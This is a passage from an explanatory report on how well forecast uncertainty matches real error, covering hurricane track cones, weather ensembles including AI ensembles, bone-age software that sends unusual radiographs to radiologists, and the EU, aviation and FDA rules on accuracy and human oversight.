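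PreventionWeb reports that two-thirds was chosen as a compromise between cones that are too narrow and too broad. In 2026 the Center introduced an experimental version for a 90% level, and the National Weather Service invited comments until 30 November in *Soliciting Comments on the Experimental Tropical Cyclone Track and Error Cone Graphics* (2026). The experimental cone uses ellipses instead of circles because the errors in a storm's forecast speed and direction can differ in size. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Products and Services Update for 2026 Hurricane Season*, the two half-axes are based on the 90th percentiles of these two errors, and each ellipse should contain the storm 90% of the time.

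Whether the ellipses contain 90% of storm positions depends on how the Center combines the percentiles. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, an ellipse whose half-axes are the two separate 90th percentiles would contain only about 74% of positions, because an error of either kind, or a combination of both, can put a storm outside it. Reaching 90% would take half-axes about 30% longer. Counting how many positions fall inside the ellipses over a few seasons would show how close the actual share is to 90%.

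### Whether ensemble spread matches the error

The cone is equally wide for a storm in steady winds and for one that could turn either way. Weather-model ensembles can distinguish the two. A forecasting centre runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions, often with altered physics as well, and the predicted tracks diverge when the storm's path is hard to predict. These runs differ mainly in their assumptions about the atmosphere, whereas the members of a deep ensemble differ because of randomness in training.

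*Improving Tropical Cyclone Forecasts through Objective Ensemble Track-Error Reduction* (Wang, Allen and Ganguly, 2026) compared spread with error for American, British and European ensembles on 138 storms from 2016 to 2024. The average error of the ensembles' mean position grew from 26–38 km at the start to 684–768 km after six days. Spread stayed fairly close to error in the European ensemble at short and medium range. At long range, spread generally grew more slowly than error, so the ensembles were overconfident. Errors shared by all the runs are one possible cause, as in deep ensembles. All the storms reached Category 4 or 5, the two highest strengths, so the results may not hold for weaker ones.

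A forecaster could use spread to decide when to correct the ensemble mean, even at lead times where the spread's size in kilometres is wrong. When Wang and colleagues removed the 20% of runs that strayed farthest from the others, the error of the mean fell by 21.5% in the third of cases with the most spread and hardly changed in the rest. A machine-learning correction cut the error by 25% in the high-spread third but raised it by 18% to 22% in the other cases.

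*Anomalous Diffusion of Tropical Cyclones Observed in Huge Ensembles of Hindcasts* (2026) describes closer agreement between spread and error in an ensemble of 7,424 AI forecasts for the summer of 2023, made after the event. The ratio of spread to error was about 0.9 throughout the first seven days, and at most lead times its difference from 1 could have been due to chance. If errors follow a bell curve, a circle meant to contain two-thirds of cyclone positions would contain about 59% at this ratio.

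For AI ensembles run in real time, the evidence on track accuracy is stronger than the evidence on spread. The National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its operations in 2025. On the same set of Atlantic forecasts, the mean of Google DeepMind's ensemble had a track error of 67 nautical miles at three days, against 81 for the official forecast. At five days, its error was slightly larger than the official forecast's in the Atlantic (173 against 169) but clearly smaller in the eastern North Pacific (87 against 112). These errors are for the ensemble's mean, so they don't show whether its spread was right.

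Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, scored whole ensembles on the 2025 storms. One ensemble, FGN, is similar to a deep ensemble: it combines four independently trained networks and perturbs each to produce more members. For about 90% of 41 storms, FGN assigned a higher probability density to the storm's actual position than the European physics-based ensemble did. That score rewards accurate positions as well as suitable spread, so FGN could have scored higher and still been overconfident.

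Chalumeau and colleagues checked the spread of wind-speed forecasts directly. Each ensemble had 49 members, and the true wind should fall outside the range of a calibrated ensemble in about 2 cases out of 50. With FGN and another AI ensemble, GenCast, the true wind fell outside the range too often up to intermediate lead times, mostly because it was stronger than every member's forecast. The European ensemble's members were spread too widely. An emergency planner could therefore get a better track forecast from the AI ensembles but too little warning of extreme winds.

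The cone's width is based on real forecast errors but doesn't adjust to the individual storm, whereas the ensemble's spread does. A forecasting centre could combine the two by using conformal prediction to scale the spread, with a separate factor for each lead time because the spread is too small relative to the error at long range.

### Bone-age software that declines images

BoneXpert has a self-validation step that looks for radiographs the program is likely to analyse wrongly and rejects them, so a radiologist has to read them. In Martin and colleagues' validation study, it rejected 0.4% of the RSNA images, and the rejected images typically showed abnormal anatomy.

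On the 200 RSNA test images, the program's typical error was 0.45 years against the average of six readings. On patients from a hospital in Tübingen, many with growth disorders, it was 0.62 years. Martin and colleagues chose 121 accepted Tübingen images on which the program and the original reading disagreed strongly, and had each image read three more times. The original reading differed from the average of the new readings by more than 1.5 years in 72 cases, compared with 6 for the program. A hospital that checked the program only against routine readings would have attributed many human errors to it.

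Rejecting so few images protects against gross failures but barely raises coverage. If a hospital put 90% intervals around the estimates, coverage of the accepted images would rise only to 90.4%, even if the interval for every rejected image would have missed the true value. Rejecting images also can't be expected to catch patients whose images look normal but whose estimates are less accurate, such as the African American girls in the Los Angeles data. The tool that Schön and colleagues studied declines cases based on age instead, and its larger gaps for children with genetic or hormonal disorders occurred among patients it had accepted.

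These rejection rates and errors come from archived images. A clinic with older equipment or more unusual patients might see many more rejections.

### What the rules ask for

No rule or guidance discussed here requires a prediction interval to reach its nominal coverage. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. The provider must declare the accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. A maker of bone-age software could meet that duty by reporting an average error in months, but a doctor could not tell from that figure whether the "90%" intervals contain 90% of readings.

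Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), override the output and stop the system. A radiologist can therefore reject an estimate, but the article doesn't require the software to decline any cases, or the hospital to plan who reads the declined ones and how quickly. The freedom to override is a weak substitute for such a plan, because clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study missed more needed treatments after the model abstained than they did without AI.

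Article 72 of the Act does require providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform after sale. Under the original timetable, the high-risk requirements would apply to the uses listed in the Act from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

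Aviation guidance comes closest to defining what should happen in doubtful cases. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define the conditions in which a system may operate and to monitor whether its inputs stay within them. It also asks them to indicate how reliable an output is and to provide procedures for users to follow when the monitoring raises a warning. The paper isn't binding, and applicants choose the numerical level of reliability. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on more formal specifications.

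The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that makers report performance with confidence intervals, including for subgroups of patients, and encourages plans for monitoring devices after sale. Those intervals show how precisely a device's average accuracy has been estimated. Even if that estimate is very precise, the ranges the device gives doctors for individual children could be badly calibrated. The subgroup results are more useful for deferral because they can reveal groups whose cases a human should read.

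### What operational records add, and what they leave out

The hurricane record tests the whole forecasting process as it changes, including new models, new observations and the forecasters' own judgement, whereas a benchmark normally tests a frozen model on a fixed dataset. The record shows how quickly old errors become poor predictors of new ones, which a random split can't show. The winter air-quality sensor record shows the reverse case, in which intervals became too narrow.

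Even this record is incomplete, because the Center scores a forecast only if the storm is still a tropical cyclone at the time the forecast refers to. Of its 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, it scored 215 at 12 hours and 64 at five days. Many storms didn't last that long, so the five-day errors and the circles based on them describe only longer-lived storms.

Missing outcomes are a more serious problem for software that handles cases without human review. A hurricane's position becomes known regardless of the forecast, but a hospital has no outcomes for the radiographs it leaves to the software. The hospital could have radiologists read a random sample of them. If the software accepted 10,000 images a year, reading one in fifty would give 200 outcomes, enough to distinguish 90% coverage from 80% but not from 88%.

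Publication is selective too. The Center reports every season, and its 2025 report shows an Atlantic track error at 48 hours of 53.4 nautical miles, narrowly missing the official target of 52. For bone age, though, the most detailed figures on rejected images come from a study co-written by the program's maker. A hospital that stops using a program because of poor estimates has little reason to write a paper about it, so published accuracy is probably higher than accuracy across all the hospitals that tried the software.
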